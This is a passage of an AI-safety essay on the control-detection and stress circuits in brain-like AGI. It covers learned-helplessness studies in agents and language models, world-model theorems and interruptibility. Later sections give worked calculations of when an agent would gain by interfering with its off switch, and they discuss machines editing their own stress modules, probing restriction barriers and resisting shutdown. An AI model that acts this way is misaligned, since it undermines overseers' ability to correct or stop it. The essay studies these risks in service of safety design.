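A simulation without any stress circuit also produced something like giving up. Hu (2026), in *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors*, trained agents to deal with threats, prey and possible allies. Each agent predicted the result of each available action and did nothing if all the results looked too bad. Among agents that relied on dominance, this inaction never occurred when threats were mild or moderate, but averaged 15.2% when they were severe. Agents that relied on being useful to others never gave up in this way and mostly made friends instead.

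Hu reasonably interprets the inaction as a rational response to overwhelming risk, but doing nothing was a built-in option with a built-in trigger, so the simulation can't show that giving up would appear by itself. A further 1,000 runs with dominance-seeking agents under severe threat also make the inaction look less rational. In 704 of them, the agents gave up about 20% of the time on average, while in the other 296 they almost never gave up and were friendlier. The settings were identical, and Hu attributes the split to the chance order of early events. Many agents therefore gave up in a world where something else would have worked. A planner can make the same mistake as a helpless rat if early bad luck has taught it to expect too little.

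It can also make the opposite mistake and persist too long. In the invented case, a machine that began 99% sure the task was possible would carry on for 55 failures instead of 11. One that began at even odds but valued success at 4,000 would carry on for 57. Neither would be irrational by its own figures. The calculation also needs an estimate of whether the machine's actions can make any difference, which the detector supplied. If the designer removed the detector as well, that estimate would have to come from somewhere else.

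For ordinary work, the reply is still mostly right. A planner with decent estimates should stop at better moments than a stress response would, and a cap on the number of attempts could catch many of the cases it gets wrong. Restrictions are harder to handle because testing one may take the machine very little effort, while getting past it may bring a large reward. A planner that weighs only effort and reward will keep trying, because it leaves out the harm to other people that should make it stop. Unless the designer includes that harm in the calculation, or enforces the restriction in a way the machine can't trade off against its goals, better planning will just make the machine better at getting past restrictions.

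## Whether a capable agent would learn to estimate control anyway

Removing the control detector leaves a planner without a built-in estimate of whether its actions make a difference, but it could still acquire one through ordinary learning. An agent that gets good at reaching its goals has to learn what its actions do, and it can then easily work out how much they matter. If this argument is right, a brain-like AGI without the detector could stay ignorant of its own control only if it were incompetent.

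### Reading an agent's knowledge off its choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent gains this knowledge in becoming competent, at least in a simplified world. The world has a finite number of states, and each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees which state the world is in, and it always does the same thing given the same goal and history.

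A goal can have several steps, which the agent must complete in order, and it can offer alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, through a series of steps that all have to work, or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest alternative. For every goal up to a maximum depth n, an agent with failure rate d must have a chance of success at least 1 − d times the best possible chance. If d = 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect one.

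If the robot goes looking for the engineer, it is acting as though the repair is less likely to work. Richens and colleagues turned this kind of choice into a way of measuring P. With the earlier button, a light comes on with probability 0.8 after a press and 0.2 otherwise. An experimenter tells the agent to press the button a fixed number of times and to aim for the light to come on either at most r times or more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these goals. When r is small, a competent agent chooses "more than r". As the experimenter raises r, the agent eventually switches to "at most r". A perfect agent switches when r is about 80% of the number of presses, which reveals the 0.8. Similar goals about not pressing reveal the 0.2, and the experimenter never has to look inside the agent.

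An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. The theorem limits how far off the recovered probability, P̂, can be:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))]

Suppose n = 101 and d = 0.1. P(1 − P) is 0.16 for both 0.8 and 0.2, so the error in each is at most √(0.32/90), or about 0.06. The two errors can add up, so the contingency estimated from the agent's choices is within 0.12 of its true value, 0.6. For a light that comes on half the time whatever the agent does, the estimate is within 0.15 of zero. The two ranges don't overlap, so an agent this competent can't treat a working button and a dead one alike across all these goals.

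The agent could still miss a weak effect. If pressing raised the chance of light only from 0.45 to 0.55, the possible error would be larger than the effect unless the agent's goals were more than about 220 steps deep. Rare effects are also easy to miss. For an outcome with a 1% chance, the error can be 1.5 percentage points, so the agent might not know whether the outcome ever happens.

The recovered probabilities amount to the actor model from the earlier account of control estimates. Averaging them over how often the agent takes each action gives the spectator model, so the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains everything needed for a control estimate. This does not show that the agent ever does the calculation itself.

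The theorem's assumption that the agent is competent at every goal is demanding, but the proof uses only n either-or goals. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The probabilities recovered from the agents' choices still became more accurate, on average, as the agents mastered deeper goals.

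### Short-sighted agents and permanent shutdown

Richens and colleagues proved that the theorem does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To get the light on this turn, an agent needs to know only that pressing gives the better chance, not how much better. It would press whether the chances were 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.51 and 0.49. Even if it were perfect at such goals, we could not infer useful bounds on either probability from its choices.

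Rats can learn to escape a shock with their control detector silenced, perhaps partly because stopping a shock that is already happening requires almost no knowledge of how much control they have. A machine built for quick reactions could also work without that knowledge, but an AGI that had to manage a six-month project would need some estimate of its control.

The other gap is that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a competent agent knows which of its actions would lead to permanent shutdown, or prevent it. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, because the measurement depends on trying the same action many times and coming back after each try. An agent can't come back from permanent shutdown, though a pause followed by a restart would fit the assumption. An AGI could still learn about permanent shutdown in other ways, such as by reading, so nobody should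 count on its ignorance.

### Random choices, hidden states and uneven skill

Two later papers changed the other assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, first allowed the agent to act at random. Randomness hides some of what an agent knows. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could toss a coin over every either-or goal and reveal nothing, because a coin toss already gives it at least half the best possible chance. Below 0.5, the probabilities are still recoverable, but the error can be larger. For a goal that involves m tries, and so has a depth of 2m + 1, the limit is

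|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P)L / m] + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln[2(1 − d) / (1 − 2d)]

At a depth of 101, m is 50. With d = 0.1, the error for the button is at most about 0.10 for each probability, which is small enough to distinguish a contingency of 0.6 from zero.

Cifuentes then let the agent see only part of the world's state. The result holds, but only because the goals still refer to the true state. If a screen hid the light from the agent, an experimenter could still set it the goal of getting more than r lights. To do well it would have to know the odds, although it would never see whether it had succeeded. If its goals concerned only what it could observe, it might not need the odds. The proof also gives the agent unlimited time. After its first choice, wandering at random until the right situation comes up is as good as any other strategy, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay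 might make the result false. Real machines have deadlines and usually judge success by what they can observe, so the extension is less reassuring than it looks. It also keeps the assumption that rules out permanent shutdown.

In Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, the target is the idea that one failure rate could hold for every goal. They proved that if an agent is imperfect and bases each choice only on its goal and the current state, there is always some deep enough goal at which it does worse than any failure rate below 1 allows. Their own theorem therefore asks for competence only at goals that test a single link, such as the one from pressing the button to the light:

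|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/[2(n + 1)(1 − 2d)] + dP(1 − P)/(1 − 2d)

This limit is tighter for the button, but somebody has to check the agent on each link separately, and each check requires already having a good estimate of the true probability.

| Result | What the agent must be like | Largest error in each probability | Largest error in the contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Never random, sees the full state, competent at all goals up to the given depth | 0.06 | 0.12 |
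| Cifuentes | Can be random and see only part of the state, competent at all goals up to the given depth | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Lu and colleagues | Never random, sees the full state, passes a check on the link in question | 0.03 | 0.05 |

*All figures are for the 0.8/0.2 button, with a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1.*

Lu and colleagues also tried their check in a maze with 625 squares, using an agent that had explored only some of it. When they put a key and a door where the agent had passed the check, it took nearly the best route to both. When they put a pen and paper where it had failed, it often got stuck going in circles. A relearned estimate of control would probably be patchy in the same way. For example, an AGI might know well what its edits do to a program but have little idea whether its emails change anyone's mind.

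### Whether full omission would leave an agent

A designer could go further and remove everything that lets the machine respond to the effects of its actions, including general learning. It's doubtful that the result would be an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

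Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips to the side it didn't choose one time in four. It therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time if it chooses right and 30% if it chooses left. If the ice got worse and the mouse slipped three times in four, these figures would swap, and a mouse that had learned about the change would choose left. If it slipped half the time, the contingency would be zero. The mouse would get the cheese half the time whichever side it chose, so it would have no reason to prefer either.

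A thermostat doesn't adapt like this. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat goes on switching it on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat isn't an agent by itself, although a thermostat together with its designers is, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known. They take the same view of most policies that come out of reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different world, so it counts as an agent, but the frozen policy generally doesn't. (The line is blurrier for today's language models, which can adjust to a changed tool without any retraining if someone describes the change to them.)

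A machine left with no way to detect the effects of its actions would be like the thermostat. It might be useful, but it couldn't learn to use a new tool, so it wouldn't be an AGI. However, this definition doesn't show that every agent estimates its control. An agent that repeats whatever has worked before will also eventually change its behaviour if its actions stop working, and it can do this without comparing what happens with and without them. The stronger claim, that an agent must estimate its control, depends on the agent being competent at goals with several steps, which Richens and colleagues assume.

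Kenton and colleagues also give a test for whether an agent values something for its own sake. The experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up and lets the mouse learn this. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The same test could distinguish a drive for autonomy from an interest in control only as a means to other things. An AGI that had merely relearned to estimate control should lose interest in a choice once it learns that the choice affects nothing else it wants, whereas many of the people who paid to choose their own images would not have lost interest.

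### Yoked language models

The theorems are about what a competent agent must know. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) repeated the 1967 dog experiment with language models to study what having control does to a machine. Models have an advantage over dogs here because two copies of a model can start out identical. Two dogs are different individuals, and the shocks always end when the dog with control presses, so their timing suits that dog better than its partner.

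Schulz used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 0.6 billion parameters, and trained only part of its last few layers. The model played a text game in which it answered A or B twice, so there were four possible sequences. It had already learned to answer B and then A. The first experiment used pairs of copies of this model. One copy in each pair played 512 rounds in which B then A earned a reward 90% of the time and any other sequence earned one 10% of the time. The other, yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Each copy also lost a fifth of a reward whenever it started with B, to represent the effort of pressing a panel.

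Over eight pairs, the copies with control gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds. The yoked copies gave it in 634 and drifted towards answering A twice, which avoided the penalty. The yoked dogs had similarly pressed less.

Schulz then wiped everything except the models' weights and trained both copies on a new version of the game with different answer symbols. Each copy learned each of the four sequences in a separate run. Schulz scored each copy by how much it improved on its own starting point, averaged over the training. The copies with control improved more in all eight pairs. On two of the four sequences they started behind their twins, and after four training steps they were ahead by about 10 and 12 percentage points. Both kinds of copy ended up equally good, so control affected only how fast they learned.

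Another group of copies had no reward training at all. They learned about as fast as the yoked copies, so lacking control had done little or no harm. The copies that had control learned faster because having it helped them.

The benefit might also have come from practice, since the copies with control had each practised one sequence about 500 times. Schulz trained more copies to imitate their answers without the rewards, and these gained 3.35 points over the copies with no reward training, compared with 3.81 for the copies with control. Practice could therefore account for most of the benefit in this experiment.

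The second experiment ruled out that explanation. In each of 16 pairs, both copies trained on the same prewritten list of answers and received two rewards in every batch of eight rounds. One copy's rewards always went to the two rounds with B and then A, while the other's went to two rounds picked at random. The new task had three possible answers, required three in a row, and taught the correct ones directly. In every pair, the copy whose rewards had depended on the answers learned this task faster.

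| Comparison | Extra improvement, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: control against yoked, 8 pairs | 4.02 | 2.76 to 5.16 |
| The same with 8 new starting models | 3.02 | 2.47 to 3.57 |
| The same with a model about three times larger, 4 starting models | 3.90 | 2.29 to 5.51 |
| Control against no reward training | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| Yoked against no reward training | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |
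| Second experiment: rewards that followed the answers against random rewards, 16 pairs | 8.67 | 7.71 to 9.45 |

*The first five rows measure reward after costs, and the last measures the probability of a correct answer.*

Schulz also looked for the source of the advantage in the first experiment by building a simplified mathematical model of each copy from its weights before the new task began. These models predicted the size of the advantage well. When Schulz gave both models in a pair the same response to training but let them keep their own starting answers, the predicted advantage almost disappeared. So the copies with control differed in how far each training step moved them, which a test of their current answers wouldn't reveal.

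The models were small and played button games, and Schulz rewarded a rule they already knew. In the replication with new starting models, the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero when the new task required the reverse sequence. In the second experiment, the copies with control also began the new task 2.92 points ahead. The score subtracts that head start, but starting ahead can still affect how fast a model improves.

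Control had a lasting benefit even in models with no stress response to suppress. This differs from immunization in dogs, where inescapable shock did harm and control prevented it. In the models, control added a benefit and its absence did little harm. A designer who removed both the detector and the stress response from an AGI might therefore lose immunization but keep the benefit seen in the models.

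The experiments don't show that the models estimated their control. Consistent rewards repeatedly push a model's weights in the same direction, while random rewards push them in all directions. Schulz leaves open whether that consistency alone explains the result. If it does, having control changed the models even though nothing in them detected it.

### Knowledge that never reaches the stress response

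Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it for anything in particular. In the designs in question, a relearned estimate of control could serve planning without reaching the stress response. The machine would then become passive even though its own estimate showed that its work was succeeding.

Byrnes argues that the cortex learns from scratch, so the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent a given idea, and evolution can't wire an innate reaction to them. He says this is why mice have a separate bird detector in the brainstem. For the same reason, an AGI that relearned to estimate control would probably store the estimate somewhere its designer hadn't chosen, with no connection to the stress module.

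But learned thoughts do affect innate reactions somehow, since the thought of cake can make a person want to eat it. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes's series of posts, traces every human desire, including those for compassion and justice, directly or indirectly to innate rewards. On that account, a person can desire justice only if the learned idea of justice has become linked to something innate. A relearned estimate of control might become linked to innate reactions in at least three ways.

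One way an agent might learn to estimate control is through a trained connection. If the stress module accepted an input from the learning side, and training adjusted that input to predict when bad events would stop, the input could come to carry something like a control signal. The rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex showed no sign of this, but they had only one session to learn. The drug had also blocked the most likely route for such a signal, because it silenced the source of nearly all the raphe's direct input from the cortex.

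What the machine had learned could also affect its stress through its expectations, if the stress came from disappointments. A machine that expected 99 explanations for a software fault to fail before one succeeded might hardly be disappointed by the first 50 failures. This wouldn't need a special connection, because a learner trained by reward already compares what it gets with what it expected. But confidence in its control could increase the machine's stress, because it would expect to succeed and each failure would disappoint it more. With the dedicated circuit, control reduces stress instead.

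Finally, a machine that understood its own design could deliberately reduce its stress, as people do when they take a holiday or medication. It might choose easier tasks, ask its developers for a reset or, if it had access, edit its stress module. Developers would presumably welcome a request for a reset but worry about the machine editing the module.

All of this is speculation, but a designer could settle much of it through the design of the stress module. If the module only counted failed attempts and the machine couldn't change its settings, the first two routes and most of the third would be closed. The relearned estimate of control would then help the machine plan but do almost nothing to reduce its stress. Opening a route would let the machine recover some stress suppression, but the designer would no longer know exactly what controlled the suppression.

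### How few drives might be enough

Byrnes thinks a powerful AGI could need very few innate drives. Besides curiosity, he suggests it may need a drive to pay attention to people and their language. Without this drive, a curious machine might spend forever studying the shapes of clouds or the output of a simple pattern-generating program. Like curiosity, the drive might matter only early in training. His list includes neither a control detector nor a stress response, but he expects an agent to seek control anyway once it learns how useful control is.

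A rival view holds that the brain's main learning signal is empowerment, a measure of how much information an agent's actions carry about the future state of the world. Empowerment is close to the transfer entropy that the two-model estimate of control approximates, except that an agent driven by empowerment is rewarded for increasing it. If this view is right, some form of control estimate belongs in category A, the things an AGI can't do without, and comes with a drive for more control. A designer could still leave out the stress response, but not that drive.

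Byrnes replies that a curious agent would come to value influence by reasoning about means and ends, so it doesn't need a separate drive. His answer seems simpler, but without an AGI nobody can check whether curiosity and attention to people would be enough. The essay in Asterisk gives a reason to doubt that they would. Its author proposed in 2016 that evolution probably gave the brain many highly specific training signals, which teach different parts of the cortex what an animal needs to learn. If some of those signals are essential, the minimum list would be longer, and control detection could be on it.

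In any case, a short list of drives would cover only what an AGI needs to be capable, not what it needs to be safe. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) says Byrnes wants researchers to work out the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them and install them in AGIs. An AGI with only the minimum drives could be very good at estimating what it controls but have no innate reason to care how its use of that control affects others.

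## Weakening the circuit by degree or only towards overseers

A designer could weaken the circuit instead of keeping it intact or deleting it, and could choose both the strength of the change and its scope, meaning the situations it covers. In software it would be easy to halve the control signal, or to raise the threshold θ at which the agent treats a situation as controllable. A designer could also weaken the circuit only where it concerns the agent's overseers, so that the agent expected to succeed at its work but not to have any control over its off switch.

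### When a small change stops everything

Suppose an agent can try a new job up to ten times. Each try subtracts 1 from its reward and each success adds 5. A try succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent has control over the result, and never succeeds otherwise. Let q be the probability the agent assigns, before it starts, to having control.

One success would settle the matter, since success is impossible without control. Every later try would then be worth 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3 on average, and the nine remaining tries would be worth 27. If the agent plans to quit should the first try fail, starting is worth

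0.8q(5 + 27) − 1

This comes to 4.12 at q = 0.2, so the agent starts, but to −0.49 at q = 0.02, so it doesn't. If it doesn't start, it never sees a result that could correct its belief, even if it had control all along. A more patient plan wouldn't help, because a single failure would lower q from 0.02 to about 0.004.

The break-even value of q is about 0.039. On this plan, an agent that really has control earns 24.6 on average whether q is 0.2 or 0.05, but nothing if q is 0.03. A designer who lowered the belief in steps would see no effect until q fell below the break-even value, and then a complete stop.

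The break-even point also falls as the job gets longer, from 0.25 with one try available to about 0.004 with a hundred. The same pessimistic belief could therefore stop an agent from attempting short jobs but not long ones. Removing the detector but keeping the stress response has roughly the opposite effect, because stress builds up over a long job.

Weakening the control signal to the stress response can also produce a sudden change. In the invented model of daily setbacks, a machine becomes passive when its stress level reaches 15. With ten setbacks a day, the level approaches 20(1 − c), where c is the share of new stress that the signal blocks. The machine keeps working if c is 0.3, because the level stays below 14, but it becomes passive on the fourth day if c is 0.2.

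Real agents would probably change less sharply, because their tasks vary and their choices are partly random. An agent that occasionally tried things it expected to fail would eventually discover that it had control.

### Agents that learned to stand still

Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found one sudden stop and one gradual decline in agents trained to reach goals in small grid worlds. Prasad changed one reward setting at a time, at four strengths, to produce behaviour resembling different psychological disorders.

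Prasad penalised the agent for every step forward to imitate depression, and whenever a threat was in view to imitate anxiety. The anxiety penalty served as a measure of how well the agent could cope. The anxious agents could take a corridor lined with lava to a large reward, or an open route to a reward 15% as large.

| Setting and behaviour | None | Weakest | Second | Third | Strongest | After removing the strongest |
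|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for moving: share of actions that were forward steps | 81% | 73% | 71% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Penalty for threats in view: choice of the lava route | 73% | 43% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 20% |

Prasad describes both effects as graded, but the penalty for moving did little at the first two strengths and then stopped the agents completely. The same thing happened in a three-dimensional world where the agents saw only raw images, with forward steps falling from 72% of actions to 5% between one penalty strength and the next.

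The last column comes from only five training runs per setting, but it should worry a designer who hopes to vary the strength and then restore it. Prasad took the worst-affected agents, removed the charge or penalty, and kept training them, but most of the effect remained. An agent that stands still doesn't find out that moving has become worthwhile, and one that avoids the lava route doesn't learn that the route has become painless.

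Offering the anxious agents a bonus for reaching the lava route failed because they never went there to collect it. Prasad had more success with a version of exposure therapy, penalising the safe route and then gradually reducing that penalty to zero. Once the penalty was gone, the agents chose the lava route 93% of the time. Prasad didn't try anything similar on the agents that stood still.

These agents had no control detector, and penalizing effort differs from lowering a belief about control. But a brain-like AGI could also learn a policy that cuts off the evidence against it, because an agent that stops trying can't find out that trying would work. This habit may not wear off in a few days, as a rat's passivity does.

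### Stimulating the human prefrontal cortex

Exciting the prefrontal cortex of rats during inescapable shock protects them as though they could control the shock. In two studies, a laboratory in Tromsø tried something similar in people by passing a weak electric current through the scalp, and got conflicting results.

Csifcsák, Bjørkøy and colleagues (2021), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation above the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Decision-Making*, had 103 adults play a card game in which they had to learn which cards to pick up and which to leave on the table. In the first round, about half received a partner's wins and losses in shuffled order, so their own choices had no effect on their results. During that round, some people in each group got 15 minutes of current above the medial prefrontal cortex, while the others got a sham version that lasted only seconds at a time.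 Everyone had control in the second round, which used new cards.

Among people who had lacked control, those who got the real current improved more between rounds, by 0.63 standard deviations. The current made no clear difference to people who had control throughout. It is hard to tell whether the improvement means the current protected people from helplessness. People without control had no right answers to learn in the first round, so their scores from that round are a poor baseline for measuring improvement. The first round also may not have made anyone helpless, since these people did about as well in the second round as those who had always had control, and didn't report feeling less in control.

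Sedlinská, Bolte and colleagues (2023), in *Transcranial direct-current stimulation enhances Pavlovian tendencies during intermittent loss of control*, made the loss of control easier to notice. They analysed 57 people who played three rounds. In the middle round, results were random, wins became rarer, and people reported less control. The electrodes and current were the same as before.

This time the current strengthened people's Pavlovian tendency to pick up cards that could bring wins and leave cards that could bring losses. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations in the middle round. Sedlinská and colleagues had predicted that the current would weaken this tendency. A model of people's choices also suggested that the current made them less ready to act, during the middle round and after control returned. Overall accuracy didn't change.

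Sedlinská and colleagues suggest that the current has different effects depending on whether people notice they have lost control. That is possible, but the two studies also differed in how often people won, and both relied on simulations to estimate which parts of the brain the current reached. So far, the human evidence doesn't show whether to turn the setting up or down. A designer working with a faithful copy would do better to adjust the control signal itself than the activity of a whole simulated region, which also does many other jobs.

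### How often trying pays

Weakening the detector will make an agent give up sooner only if giving up depends on control. In *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*, Teodorescu and Erev (2014) found that how often trying paid off predicted people's exploration better than their perceived control or the average reward did, so giving up may depend more on that frequency than on control. A simple model in which people decide from a small sample of past experiences reproduced the findings.

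An invented example shows why frequency could matter so much. Suppose each try costs 1. In one job a try pays 20 a tenth of the time, and in another it pays 2.5 four-fifths of the time. After the cost, both jobs earn an average of 1 per try. Suppose an agent recalls three random past tries and carries on only if they made a profit overall. It will carry on about 27% of the time in the first job and 90% in the second.

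Hew and Bramley (2026), in *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, varied control and reward separately and seemed to find the opposite. Their 93 participants moved two sliders to keep a third inside a target zone. They lost 1 point for each adjustment and earned 5 for each step that the third slider spent in the zone. For the first three rounds, half the participants had sliders with weak, unreliable effects and a lot of added noise. The size of the zone also varied between participants. Everyone then had three rounds with good sliders and the same size of zone as before.

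People who had practised with bad sliders made about 4.6 fewer adjustments in the later rounds, which had 30 steps each. The size of the zone made no clear difference to how often people acted. Adding people's ratings of their own control and several other measures didn't improve the prediction.

The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations as well as it seems to, because adjustments were also rewarded less often with bad sliders. Based on Hew and Bramley's counts for the practice rounds, about 22% of adjustments were rewarded with good sliders and 8% with bad ones, compared with 18% for the large zone and 12% for the small one. Changing the sliders therefore altered the frequency of reward more than changing the zone size did. Hew and Bramley call zone size an imprecise way to vary reward, and note that they changed the sliders' strength and the noise together.

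If frequency matters most, weakening the detector may do less than a designer expects, and strengthening it may not keep a machine working at tasks where success is rare, such as finding a software fault. A better memory might help more. The invented agent gives up on a profitable job because it recalls only its last three tries, but a machine could easily use its whole record.

### Whether helplessness stays in one place

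Weakening the circuit only towards overseers raises a different problem, because helplessness can spread to new settings, as it did in the 1967 dogs. A designer who wanted a machine to expect no control over its off switch but normal control over everything else would have to prevent that spread.

Lieder, Goodman and Huys (2013) modelled how learned helplessness generalises in *Learned helplessness and generalization*. In their account, as summarised in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, the learner attributes results to its situation rather than to the action it chose, and so comes to expect much the same result from every action available there. This could be useful for an off switch, because a machine that had failed to influence the switch in one way would expect other ways to fail too, without trying them all. But the outcome depends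 on how the machine divides the world into situations. If it took the relevant situation to be "people are supervising me", it might become helpless at nearly all its work.

The model by Rigoli and colleagues tracks the spread with two estimates of control. Their simulated rat has one for each cue, and a general one that it updates on every trial and carries into new situations:

general ← general + η(specific − general)

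The rat first received a cue after which shock came 90% of the time whatever it did. It then received a new cue, after which pulling a chain avoided the shock 90% of the time. If the rat had been through 500 trials with the first cue, its goal-directed system could still control its behavior when the new cue appeared, but after 7,000 trials it froze instead. With an invented η of 0.001 and a starting value of 1, the general estimate would be 0.61 after 500 trials with the first cue and about 0.001 after 7,000.

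The same formula suggests that a machine's lack of control over its off switch might have little effect on its work. Suppose the switch accounts for one in every hundred of its experiences, and the machine's control is 0 in those and 1, or full control, in the rest. Its general estimate of control then settles around 0.99. But confidence from its work would also spread to restrictions, so when the machine met an unfamiliar one, it would start from that high estimate and expect to be able to do something about it. Immunization in rats carries over to new settings in much the same way.

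People don't all generalise to the same extent. In the robber and factory games, Granwald and colleagues estimated that a model with a single shared starting belief was the better fit for only 58% of participants in the first round and 69% in the second. A model with separate beliefs fitted the rest better. Keeping such beliefs separate therefore seems possible, but these games lasted minutes, and the machine would have to do it for its whole working life.

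### A belief about the off switch

Software makes the separation easier in one respect, because a designer could give the off switch its own estimate, fix that estimate at zero, and exclude it from the general estimate. The designer would then have to specify what counts as the off switch.

An operator can stop a machine by pressing a button, cutting the power, revoking its passwords or deciding to replace it. If the fixed estimate covers only the button, the machine can still try to influence the other methods. If it covers everything the operators might decide, the machine will expect that nothing it tells them will affect their decisions, so it will have little reason to ask questions or report mistakes.

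Some influence over shutdown is also desirable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops an earlier requirement that an agent never try to cause its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. The paper also cites a 2015 proposal by Nate Soares and colleagues that a correctable agent should tend to repair a broken shutdown button. A machine convinced that it has no effect on its shutdown has no reason to encourage people to stop it or to repair the button.

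The belief would also have to be very strong. Suppose that staying on would let the agent finish work worth 3,000, that interfering with the switch subtracts 1 from that value, and that interference works with probability 0.8 if the agent has control. The agent will then interfere unless q is below 1 in 2,400. At q = 0.02, which was low enough to stop it from attempting the ten-try job, it would still expect to gain 47 by interfering. An agent that weighed only these figures would give up ordinary work long before it stopped trying to prevent its own shutdown, so weakening the circuit everywhere is a poor way to make an agent leave its switch alone.

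If the belief is false, something also has to keep the agent from finding that out. The trap that ruins the agent's work would help, because an agent that never interferes gets no direct evidence that it could. But an accident might supply that evidence, for instance if a crash happened to delay a shutdown, and in the example a single success raises q to 1. The agent might also find out by reading about the switch.

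### Changing what interruptions teach

Another approach leaves the agent's beliefs about control alone and changes what it learns from being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) consider a learning agent whose operator sometimes presses a button to end a harmful series of actions and lead the agent somewhere safer. If the agent loses reward each time, it may learn to avoid interruptions. They call an agent safely interruptible if it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates this more exactly as a requirement that the learned policy approach one that would be optimal if no interruption ever happened again.

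Some common learning methods already have this property, depending on how they value an action. Q-learning assumes that the agent will do the best thing available in the next state, s′. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes there, including an action the operator forces on it. After a reward r, they move the old estimate towards different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, b), taken over all actions b

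Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here Q is the estimated value of an action in a state, and γ is how much the agent cares about later rewards.

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel through a corridor, for a reward of 10, or around the building, for a reward of 7. Half the time, an operator in the corridor turns it back and it gets nothing. Ignoring any discount for delay, a robot trained with Sarsa learns that entering the corridor is worth 5, so it goes around the building and has in effect learned to avoid the operator. A robot trained with Q-learning still values the corridor at 10 and keeps using it, however often the operator turns it back. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa needs only a simple change to become so. The proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent explores enough and that the operator doesn't interrupt it all the time while it is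 learning.

The robot that uses Q-learning has learned as much about the corridor as it would have with no operator there. Nothing has lowered its estimate of what its actions can do, so it has no helplessness that could spread into its work. This is a large advantage over a weakened detector for a designer who wants the system to stay competent.

Later work has concentrated on the method's limits. Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* (2017) explains the idea roughly as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received the reward it expected. That works when the agent carries on afterwards, but switching it off for good is harder because there is no next state in which it could do its best. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that a learning agent still loses reward when a trial ends early. It proposes that the button should move the agent into a simulation, where it would keep collecting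 reward and believe that nothing had happened. That might work on a simple robot, but an AGI could come to suspect the simulation and would then have a reason to distrust its operators.

Planning is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Orseau and Armstrong extended their result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. But an agent that plans as if nobody will interrupt it won't prepare for an interruption. It might start moving a heavy load without considering what happens if it is stopped halfway.

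*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general limit. It considers environments in which an agent can shut itself down and receive no further reward, or rewrite its own reward to a higher constant. No agent that simply maximises one stream of discounted reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions for correctability in every such environment. Other proposals therefore change what the agent wants. Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that compares only futures of equal length, so that it has no reason to give anything up to stay on longer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this can make the agent worse at its work and still doesn't ensure that it accepts correction. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts updates to that goal.

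The remaining option is to ensure that the agent actually lacks control. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that if nobody can guarantee that a mechanism inside the agent will stop it, regulation should rely on permissions and barriers that don't need the agent's cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with them. It also recommends milder steps, such as slowing or pausing the agent, before ending its run.

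If such a barrier held, nobody would need to weaken the control detector towards overseers, because an accurate detector would register that the agent's actions made no difference to the switch. The agent would still have to learn this, perhaps by taking people's word for it or by testing the barrier. Developers would want any testing to happen on a copy that couldn't do harm if it got through.

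## Whether any version would resist oversight less

Even if a machine couldn't reach its off switch, developers would prefer that it didn't look for ways around the switch. Whether changing the control circuit would help depends on why the machine resists. It could resist because it has a drive for autonomy, because losing control distresses it, because it learned in training to persist, or because it reasons that it can't reach its goal once people stop it. In the last case, it would resemble an engineer who fights the cancellation of her bridge because she wants the bridge built.

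### Wanting control

A machine with a drive for autonomy might object when its overseers overruled it, even if their choice was better than its own. The drive would also give it more reward to lose by being switched off. If each free choice earned a bonus of 0.01 and the machine expected to make 100,000 more of them, it would lose 1,000 points of reward.

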